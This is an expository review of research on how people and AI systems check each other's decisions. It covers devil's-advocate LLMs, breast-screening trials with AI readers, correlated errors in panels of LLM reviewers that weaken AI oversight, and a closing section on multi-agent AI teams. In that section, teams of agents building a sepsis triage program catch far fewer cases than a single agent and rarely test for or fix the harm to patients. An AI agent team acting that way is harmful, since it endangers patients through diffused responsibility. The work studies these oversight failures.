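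This favorable result may only mean that people who ask for a second opinion are more careful. Among everyone who had the button, over-reliance did not fall significantly and under-reliance rose, though decisions took no longer. People were also poor at knowing when to ask, since someone who notices nothing wrong has no reason to. Those who used the button with the more agreeable peers requested an opinion on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

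### An AI that argues with the AI

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, a now well outdated OpenAI language model, to challenge groups during their discussions. The 350 participants formed 120 groups and again predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Members made private predictions before seeing the AI's, then discussed the case and decided by majority.

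The devil's advocate argued against either the AI's prediction or the majority's first view, and it either asked three questions at the start or replied to people throughout the discussion. Of these four versions, only the one that argued against the AI's prediction throughout the discussion raised accuracy significantly.

The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about seven percentage points. It only just reached statistical significance, and the study compared four versions, so one such result could be luck. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice. The improvement came mainly from cases like those in the AI's training data. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with fewer earlier crimes out of that data, and the AI was right about only 37.5% of those in the experiment. The devil's advocate did not reliably help groups judge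 these defendants.

The successful version of the devil's advocate lengthened discussions by about 200 words and made people less happy with each other. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. They were the most accurate of all the groups but rated their own performance lowest, so an office that judged this remedy by asking its staff would probably drop it.

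A devil's advocate that always opposes the AI would object to a correct recommendation too, so its objection alone is no sign that the AI is wrong. Any benefit has to come from its reasons. In this role, GPT-3.5 sometimes produced repetitive comments or questions about facts that nobody had, and one group decided to "Let the devil dance by its own". A newer model would probably produce better reasons, but its arguments against a correct recommendation might also be more persuasive.

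### Helping a junior member to disagree

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could help someone who already disagrees but is afraid to say so. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose a team leader or a contractor. Different instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a riskier one, and the junior believed their pay depended partly on the seniors' evaluation.

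Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send GPT-4o private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they could not tell which objections came from the junior.

| Juniors' responses | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relayed objections |
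|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety, out of 7 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Overall experience, out of 7 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The private channel was supposed to increase psychological safety, or how free people feel to disagree, but lowered it. Juniors hoped their views would carry more weight coming from the AI, but the seniors dismissed those views. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also felt more rushed, because they had to follow the discussion, write to the AI and wait for its next turn. They typed more, but the increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

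Counterarguments that the AI came up with itself made juniors more satisfied, perhaps because the juniors were no longer the only ones disagreeing. But these counterarguments did not make juniors feel safer, and groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time across the whole experiment. Only 12 juniors experienced each kind of AI support. The tasks had no correct answers and the groups were not judging machine advice, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of support would help a team catch an AI's errors.

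In the grant office, hiding who raised an objection also removes a reason to take it seriously. The clerk has read the file and can answer questions about it. If the AI presents the clerk's objection, "the address looks wrong," as its own, the manager can dismiss it without knowingly ignoring the clerk.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

If reviewers see the AI's recommendation first, it can become their starting point. Asking them to record their own judgement beforehand prevents that, but people then tend to stick to what they recorded.

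The puzzle experiment showed signs of this trade-off. Teams that agreed on an answer before seeing the AI's advice abandoned fewer correct answers than teams that saw the advice first, but they also rejected more good advice. Their final scores were four percentage points lower. This is weak evidence against talking first, because these teams had started with worse private answers and had only half as long to consider the advice.

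*Beyond AI advice*, from early 2026, keeps the human and AI judgements completely separate. A person and an AI each assess the case, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice decides. The researchers call this a hybrid confirmation tree.

Suppose the clerk and the surveyor are each right about 70% of files, the AI is right about 80%, and all three err independently. The clerk and the AI are both right about 56% of files and both wrong about 6%. They disagree about the other 38%, and the surveyor settles 70% of those correctly, or 26.6% of all files. The office therefore decides 82.6% of files correctly. A majority vote among the three would be equally accurate, but here the surveyor reviews only 38% of the files.

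The researchers tested the tree on ten datasets from eight earlier studies, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The data contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. In all ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than giving the AI's advice to one person, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

The advantage comes from how the two methods settle a disagreement.

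| When the first person and the AI disagree | One person sees the AI's advice | A second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: the final answer is correct | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: the final answer is correct | 80% | 47% |

People who received correct advice that contradicted their own answer usually kept their answer. A newcomer had no earlier answer to defend, so was twice as likely to side with the AI when it was right. But the newcomer was also much more likely to side with the AI when it was wrong, since people and AI systems often find the same cases difficult. Across all cases where the AI was wrong, the tree's accuracy was about 12 points lower than that of one person with advice. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

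The tree therefore reduces under-reliance but lets more of the AI's errors through. An office that mainly wants correct decisions may accept that, but one that employs reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes should hesitate. In the example, the clerk and the AI also make the same mistake on 6% of files, and these never reach the surveyor. The office could estimate how common such files are by sending the surveyor a random sample of those on which the clerk and the AI agree.

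The comparison somewhat favors the tree over ordinary advice, because the tree uses extra human work. Two people who both had the AI's advice might also have done better. The tree also needs a tiebreaker who is good at the task. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone did barely better than chance, and in three comparisons the tree did worse than giving people the AI's advice with an explanation.

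The researchers combined judgements that people had made separately, so nobody in these datasets worked inside such a tree. The figures therefore leave out any change in effort once a clerk knows that an AI is judging the same file, or a surveyor knows that every file on the desk is disputed. They also leave out what the first person could tell the second. A clerk who has found the wrong address can show the surveyor exactly where to look. This makes the surveyor's judgement less independent, but the help seems well worth that when anyone can verify the fault in a few seconds.

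## Breast screening with AI as one of the readers

Breast screening programmes have tried something close to a hybrid confirmation tree on real patients, with a meeting instead of a single tiebreaker. In many countries, women of a certain age are regularly invited to have a mammogram, a set of breast X-rays that two specialists check for signs of cancer. These specialists, mostly radiologists, are called readers. Three large studies that began in 2021 added an AI reader. Biopsies and later diagnoses showed which readings were correct, at least for some of the women.

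### Double reading and the meeting that follows

According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the European standard is two readers, with a third to settle disagreements, while a single reader is normal in the United States. If both readers think a mammogram is normal, the woman is told so. If only one finds it suspicious, the case goes to arbitration by one or two other readers, or to a consensus meeting. Some programmes also discuss cases that both readers found suspicious. One reader's suspicion is therefore enough to hold a case back until the arbitrators or the meeting decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

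*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured what a second reader added in 99,013 screenings. The first readers' decisions led to 2,928 recalls, 616 of which found cancer. The second readers, who could not see those decisions, recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. Those 82 were 12% of all the cancers that screening detected, but only 13% of the second readers' extra recalls found cancer, compared with 21% of the first readers' recalls. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures in which double reading detected only about 70% of cancers.

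Some screening programmes let the second reader see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1.1 million women at 43 English centres, where every disagreement between readers went to arbitration. Second readers who could see that the first reader had recalled a woman were more likely to recall her too. In the laboratory studies of double checking, seeing the first verdict made some people search less, but here it made second readers copy the decision to recall. Since the two readers then agreed, the case could skip arbitration. When the second reader was blinded to the first decision, the odds of recall were about 8% lower and a slightly larger share of recalled women had cancer (22.1% instead of 20.6%). The number of cancers found did not clearly differ.

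### Three ways to add an AI

The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* distinguishes three ways to use AI. The AI can act as an independent second reader, determine how many people should read each mammogram, or mark suspicious areas for people who still make every decision. The large studies tested different arrangements.

| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany | ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden |
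|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,915 | 461,818 | 55,581 |
| What the AI did | Chose one or two readers, and marked images | Tagged normal cases, and prompted readers who had missed something | Read every mammogram independently |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 | 4.7 and 4.5 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 20.9 and 19.4 | 37.4 and 38.3 | 28.0 and 29.3 |
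| Readings by radiologists | 44% fewer | No reduction tested | 50% fewer |

The ScreenTrustCAD column compares one radiologist plus the AI with two radiologists.

The MASAI trial provides the strongest evidence because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms that the AI scored as high-risk, and one radiologist read the rest. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers detected with AI support and 262 without it. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other, which implies that only about 15% of women in the AI group had a second human reader.

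The worry was that this would let more cancers through. Researchers check by counting interval cancers, those diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one is due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93 and presents this as fewer missed cancers. The difference of 11 could easily be chance, since the results are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI support to 18% more. The trial set out to test whether AI support would cause a large increase, and the results make that unlikely.

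Screening found 76 extra cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 76 would presumably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have harmed anyone, and no trial of this length can show how many. MASAI also can't separate the effect of sorting the cases from the effect of the marks.

PRAIM was much larger but not randomised. Radiologists chose, case by case, whether to use software that showed the AI's results. Some used that software to read the mammograms it tagged as normal and then switched to another program for the rest, which moved cancers into the comparison group. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues corrected for this in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), and the table shows their corrected figures. The correction makes a large difference. Without it, detection was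 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recalls were 44.5 with AI and 38.4 without. The researchers left interval cancers to a later follow-up.

In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and the AI each read every mammogram without seeing the others' answers. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists, not necessarily the original ones, met to decide, with access to the AI's scores and marks. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues could then work out what each combination of readers would have found (*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, 2023).

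| Readers | Sent to the meeting | Recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing a radiologist with the AI led to more discussions but slightly fewer recalls. A radiologist and the AI together also found more cancers than two radiologists did, because their errors overlapped less. Of the 269 cancers, the AI missed 23 and both radiologists missed 19 others, though these figures would not include cancers that all three missed.

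### What the meeting did with the AI's flags

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a follow-up by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, grouped 54,991 of the women by which readers had flagged their mammograms.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Only one radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
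| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

A flag from one radiologist was three times as likely to lead to a recall as a flag from the AI. But among recalled women, those flagged by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those flagged by one radiologist. Panels seem to have trusted colleagues too much and the AI too little. The 2023 paper suggests that panels were "nudged towards a negative decision" because they knew two colleagues had already looked and found nothing.

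The 22% is an average over the women the panel did recall, so it doesn't prove that the panel should have recalled more. Suppose the AI alone flagged a few spots that look alarming once someone points to them, and many harmless specks of calcium. A panel that recalled all of the first kind and none of the second would have a low recall rate and a high yield without making a mistake. The researchers acknowledge in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* that the AI's flags may involve signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. Because 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged went home without further tests, the researchers could not tell how many of them had cancer.

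Another objection is that the AI may find many early cancers that would never have spread. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that the gap remained when the researchers counted only invasive cancers (13% against 3%).

I think the rows for women whom the AI did not flag are more informative. The panel could see the AI's low scores and still recalled 623 of these women, of whom 18 had cancer. That is 35 recalls for each cancer, compared with between four and five when only the AI had flagged the woman. So the panel seems to have discounted the AI's low scores as well as its high ones. Whether that was a mistake depends on how many unnecessary recalls are acceptable to find one cancer, because a panel that deferred to the AI here would have missed all 18.

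### Counting the cancers that arbitrators dismissed

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took old mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres and replaced the second reader's decision with a Google AI's. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases, following each centre's usual rules. The researchers had 39 months of follow-up, so they knew which women had later developed cancer, information that the Stockholm trial lacked.

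| Share of cancers flagged | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers, after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening, before arbitration | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| Cancers found at the next screening, after arbitration | 5.5% | 8.1% |

The AI more than doubled the number of early warnings, and the arbitrators dismissed most of them. Overall detection barely changed, at 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* had predicted a rise of 17.7% by simulating the same replacement with the same version of the AI on other data. The different data may explain some of the gap, but a simulation also has to assume what people will do with the AI's flags.

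The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. For 84 of them, Warren and colleagues could compare the AI's marks with the position of the tumour. The AI had marked only the right place in 24 cases, and the right place along with others in 20. In four cases it had found one tumour and missed another. In the remaining 36 it had marked the wrong place. A pair who looked at the place the AI had marked and saw healthy tissue had good reason to reject that mark, even though the woman had cancer somewhere else.

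The arbitrators also did their job in the AI's half of the comparison, raising the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8% and sparing about 3,900 women a recall. They gave too little weight to some good warnings, but fewer than the 93 cases suggest. Three-quarters of the 93 had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all arbitrated cases involving the AI, so spots that looked unchanged may have falsely reassured the arbitrators.

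### Radiologists working alone with an AI

A 2023 experiment seems to show radiologists making the opposite mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

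| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The drop is large, but the researchers scored the exact category, so a wrong answer didn't always mean a wrong decision about recall. The figures also compare two sets of mammograms, not the same mammograms with and without advice. If the 12 were harder to classify, the AI didn't cause all of the drop.

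In a smaller study published in July 2026, Yan Chen and colleagues made the missing comparison by asking ten readers to judge 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The cancers they missed with the AI are omission errors. Eye tracking also showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on those images when the readers had the AI. The AI's false alarms did not mislead them in the same way. With the AI, they correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women it had wrongly flagged, up from 21% without it.

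*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* offers similar evidence. Radiologists judging 758 examinations, half of them with cancer, were more willing to call a mammogram normal when they had AI support. They flagged 23 fewer cancers and 69 fewer healthy women than without it.

### Why the two settings produce different mistakes

Part of the contradiction disappears when the cases the AI flagged are considered separately from those it did not. Chen's readers, who worked alone, relied too much on the AI when it flagged nothing and were sceptical when it flagged something. ScreenTrustCAD hid the AI's answer during the first reading, so a lack of flags could not make readers less careful. The meeting then saw only cases that a reader or the AI had flagged. This design can show whether a panel dismisses correct flags, but it can hardly detect readers becoming less careful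 because the AI found nothing. MASAI's readers did see the AI's marks, and the trial's interval cancer results are the best evidence so far that any such loss of care did no serious harm overall.

The AI's advice was also much more reliable in Dratsch's experiment than in the Stockholm meeting. In the experiment, a radiologist who always followed the AI would have been right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms. In the meeting, about 1% of the cases that only the AI had flagged led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists who relied more on how often the AI is right than on the individual case would follow it too much in the experiment and too little in the meeting.

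People probably take an AI's alarm more seriously when it is rare, and comparing studies with different alarm rates gives this some support. In PRAIM, the software prompted a second look only if a radiologist had called a mammogram normal and the AI rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw this prompt in 0.9% of cases and accepted it about half the time. Of the 2,233 prompts, 24% led to a recall and 9% to a cancer diagnosis. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI acting as an additional reader sent 12.4% of cases to senior readers, who recalled 4% of them and found 11 cancers in 1,345 cases. The programmes also differ in many other ways.

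Experience may also matter. The radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD had a median of 17 years' experience. In Dratsch's experiment, the least experienced were the most easily led into choosing too serious a category, and *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false alarms swayed inexperienced readers of brain scans but not those with a lot of experience.

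The meeting's own contribution is harder to judge. When only the AI has flagged a case, the panel knows that two colleagues disagree with it, which is evidence as well as social pressure. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found a similar suspicion of AI without any meeting. Their second readers saw the first reader's marks and then decided alone. The odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a person. But in half the cases the second readers weren't told whether the first reader was the AI or a person, and the marks looked the same, so the AI's mistakes may just have been easier to recognise, as many were marks on harmless calcium deposits.

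None of these studies had the same radiologists judge the same flags both alone and in a meeting. A programme could test the effect of colleagues' opinions by hiding from some panels who had raised each flag. Those panels might correct fewer errors, since Sossavi's second readers corrected 19% of errors when they knew who had read first and 14% when they didn't. The grant office could run a cheaper check on its own meetings by fully investigating a random sample of the AI's objections that the clerk, the surveyor and the manager had agreed to dismiss.

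## Panels of AI reviewers and teams of AI agents

In the screening programmes, an AI joined the people already reading mammograms. Elsewhere, developers have begun to leave the whole check to AI, often to several large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The grant office could send each recommendation to three models from different companies and ask whether the file supports it. The clerk would then open a file only if at least one model objected.

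Panels of AI reviewers are attractive partly because they cost little. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models wrote 23,652 reviews of scientific papers for about $1,380, or 5.8 cents each. At that price, a panel of eight would cost less than 50 cents a paper.

The other attraction of a panel is that each model makes some odd mistakes of its own, which a different model may not repeat. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) accepts this argument for panels of "judges" (models that score another system's output), but warns that errors the judges share remain however the panel is arranged. In a test it cites, of a system that advises on children's care, the judges agreed with each other more than with physicians, and the panels matched the physicians no better than the best single judge did.

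### Eight models that score like three people

Scientific conferences are useful for measuring how much AI models have in common, because thousands of papers have several human reviews on record. Conferences are also starting to use AI reviewers. King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AAAI-26 added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review.

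In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. The study followed the stages of a real conference, in which reviewers judge a paper separately, read the authors' reply and discuss the paper before an area chair decides whether to accept it. At each stage, the researchers compared the models' judgements with the human judgements on record.

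One model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. The eight reviews combined missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), after the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Someone watching only the panel would have seen the ratings converge and might have trusted them more.

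Nine models also acted as area chairs. For 11.2% of submissions, all nine disagreed with the conference's real decision when they worked from AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they worked from human reviews. The comparison is biased in favour of the human reviews, though, because the real area chairs had read those reviews before deciding.

The researchers tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. A useful remedy has to do both, because reviewers who answer at random are also independent, and an instruction to disagree could push a panel towards random answers.

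The figure for missed weaknesses doesn't count problems that only the models noticed, and some of the human complaints were presumably wrong or trivial. A new panel of people would also miss some of what the original reviewers raised. Wei and colleagues still consider AI reviews useful for raising concerns, but advise against letting a panel of models score papers without a person involved.

The quality of individual AI reviewers doesn't seem to be the problem. King and Worthington found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), which used submissions to a 2027 conference, found that 16 of 20 models predicted the average rating of two human reviewers better than a third human did. An office that found one such model excellent and then bought seven more could easily expect too much from the additional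 seven.

### What "2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers" means

The human equivalent of a panel is the number of real people who would agree with other people's ratings as well as the panel does. It therefore depends on how good each model is and on how much the people's own errors overlap. The effective number of reviewers instead compares the panel with fully independent reviewers of the same quality.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.3. Eight models then have an effective number of 2.6. If a model's errors are typically as large as a person's, it takes about 3.1 people to match the eight models, because people's errors are also correlated. If the models improve until their errors have half the variance, with the same correlation, their effective number is still 2.6, but their human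 equivalent rises to 9.6.

So a panel's human equivalent can rise a lot without the panel becoming more diverse. In Wei and colleagues' data, each model was worth roughly one person, which suggests that the drop from eight to three comes mainly from shared errors.

Human ratings are also an unreliable standard. The NeurIPS conference twice gave the same submissions to two separate committees. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. This inconsistency makes the task harder for both people and models, so it doesn't by itself explain why the eight models did so poorly. A prejudice shared by human reviewers would be a bigger problem for the comparison. If reviewers all overrate a fashionable topic, they will predict each other's ratings well, and a model without that prejudice will look worse.

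How well an AI reviewer agrees with people also depends on which people are chosen. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), Narayanan compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two groups. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts, but at most 0.07 with five crowdworkers. A developer who reports that a panel is worth three humans should describe who those humans were.

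### Different companies, similar mistakes

AI models also make the same mistakes outside peer review. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four possible answers, models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

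Measuring this overlap requires adjusting for accuracy, because two good models will often agree simply by both being right. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82%. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance and also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

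Using this measure, they found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. If the office's AI and the model that checks it tend to overlook the same kind of forged invoice, the checker will miss the forgery and may also rate the AI's reasoning highly, because the checker would have reasoned the same way.

Goel and colleagues also looked at training a strong model on a weaker model's answers. Much of the gain came from differences in what the two models had learned, so similarity is a disadvantage when one model trains another, as it is when one model judges another.

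Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied a panel of nine models from seven families that judged how one sentence relates to another. The nine gave about as much information as two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.44. The best single model matched or beat the whole panel. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

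One objection is that the models may simply find the same questions hard. Zinner (2026) tested this on 27,842 questions in a working paper, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* The typical overlap between two models was 0.498 before adjusting for the difficulty of each question and about zero afterwards. In a later test with ten models, a small overlap remained.

That result is evidence against a hidden flaw common to all models, but it should give an office little reassurance. A forged invoice gets past three models whether they share a flaw or all find it hard to detect. The adjustment also estimates difficulty from the models' own failures. If training on similar text leaves every model unable to spot a certain kind of forgery, the calculation will count that forgery as difficult, although a surveyor might recognise it at once.

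Zinner also sorted models into groups that tended to fail on the same questions, and found that these groups had almost nothing to do with which company had developed each model. Buying one model from each of three companies therefore does not guarantee three independent reviews. The office would learn more by running all three on old files with known faults and counting the faults that all three miss.

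Some evidence seems to point the other way, because models can differ widely in their verdicts. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, three models rated nearly all of 150 papers at least a weak accept, while Anthropic's Haiku did so for 7%. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them.

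Much of this is a difference in severity. Two reviewers can disagree about almost every verdict because one is harsh and the other lenient, yet rank the papers in the same order and overlook the same flaws. Severity doesn't explain all of it, though, because the rank correlations between the models in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, so some pairs ranked the papers quite differently.

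Models also find different errors. In Hamroun's experiment, individual models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the planted flaws. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) caught 83.3% of the errors in their test by combining the detections of six models. Acting on every objection also means acting on every false alarm, and users of the researchers' public reviewing tool complained most about false positives and nitpicks. A panel of models therefore looks more useful for listing things to check than for voting on whether to pay.

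Voting is also weaker when applicants can adapt to the panel. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that asking a language model to rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. A builder who discovered that one model more readily approves invoices written in a certain style might find that the other models do too.

Human reviewers may be losing some of their independence as they use these tools. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper have become more alike in both their wording and their criticisms, although it could not establish that language models were the cause. If the clerk and the surveyor each ask the same chatbot to summarise the file, having two people check it adds little independence.

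### How people respond to a panel of AIs

Often a person still makes the decision after seeing advice from several AIs. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied this online with 348 people in *More Isn't Always Better*. Participants read short profiles and predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer.

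Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, rather than a language model. The researchers chose trees whose predictions varied, though each was right on exactly 35 of 50 test cases. GPT-4o turned each tree's reasons into a short explanation, and participants had to pick out the facts in that explanation before they could continue.

Small panels made people more accurate than a single adviser did, but larger panels brought no further gain. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority vote of three advisers would have been right 78% of the time and a majority vote of five 84%. Either the advisers' errors overlapped or people could not make use of the extra advice.

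People relied too much on a panel of AIs when its members strongly agreed. A single dissenting AI eased the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at telling when to follow the advice, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to information overload. On average, making the AIs seem more human did not change the pressure to conform.

People have some reason to trust a unanimous panel, since agreement is evidence if the advisers are reasonably independent. Suppose two advisers are each right 70% of the time. When they agree, they are right 84% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 75% of the time if the correlation is 0.5. The person sees two matching answers in both cases. Language models may share more errors than the trees in this experiment, which researchers picked for their variety, so consensus among models could deserve even less weight.

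This gives the grant office a reason to show the clerk each model's answer instead of a summary such as "approved by majority", which would hide a lone objection. The office could also tell the clerk how often files that all three models approved have later turned out to be faulty. The dissent effect can't help with those files, because when every model makes the same error, none dissents.

### A team of agents that missed more sepsis

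Models in a panel comment on finished work. AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as files and program code, and divide the work among themselves. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked in *Aligning AI Teams* whether a model that behaves responsibly alone still does so when it works with copies of itself.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents worked from 400 synthetic patient records. The researchers ran the finished program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis.

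The instructions set two targets that no program could meet together, so the agents had to choose which one to miss. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Catching 27 of the 28 cases would cost about $1,445 a patient, even if the program never treated anyone unnecessarily. A program that stayed within budget could treat only 14 people, so at least half of those with sepsis would go home untreated.

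In the basic team, a project manager divided the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not talk to each other directly. All nine agents ran on the same model. The researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times per model and measured safety by the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the program the same model built alone. The drop was about 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

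The models ranked differently on another task, so more capable models may not always make worse teams. When agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, while the other four models lost between 12 and 17. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of the model working alone, or from the team's results on a different task.

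### The evidence for diffused responsibility

The researchers suspected that responsibility for patients had spread across the team until no agent took it on. A coder working on one part may never run the whole program, and so never find out that it sends sick patients home. An agent that does find out may decide that someone else is responsible for the problem.

To check, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent in each run tested the whole program, whether any noticed harm to patients, and whether any then tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents, even though a team had nine chances to do so.

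They then compared single agents with teams again, across all the models, while allowing for these differences.

| What the comparison allows for | Single agent's advantage in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Only which model the agents used | 24 points |
| Also whether any agent tested the whole program | 18 points |
| Also whether any agent noticed the harm | 17 points |
| Also whether any agent tried to fix it | 4 points |

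The three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap, but more than half of the gap disappears only in the last row, which adds attempts to fix the program. Such an attempt is very close to the outcome itself, because programs would be expected to catch more sepsis when somebody tried to make them do so. The decline in testing is more informative, because it comes earlier and nothing in the cost target required it.

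There are two other reasons for caution. The model that read the transcripts was given the number of patients each program had missed, which could have biased its judgement, although it had to support every finding with an exact quotation. On the news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

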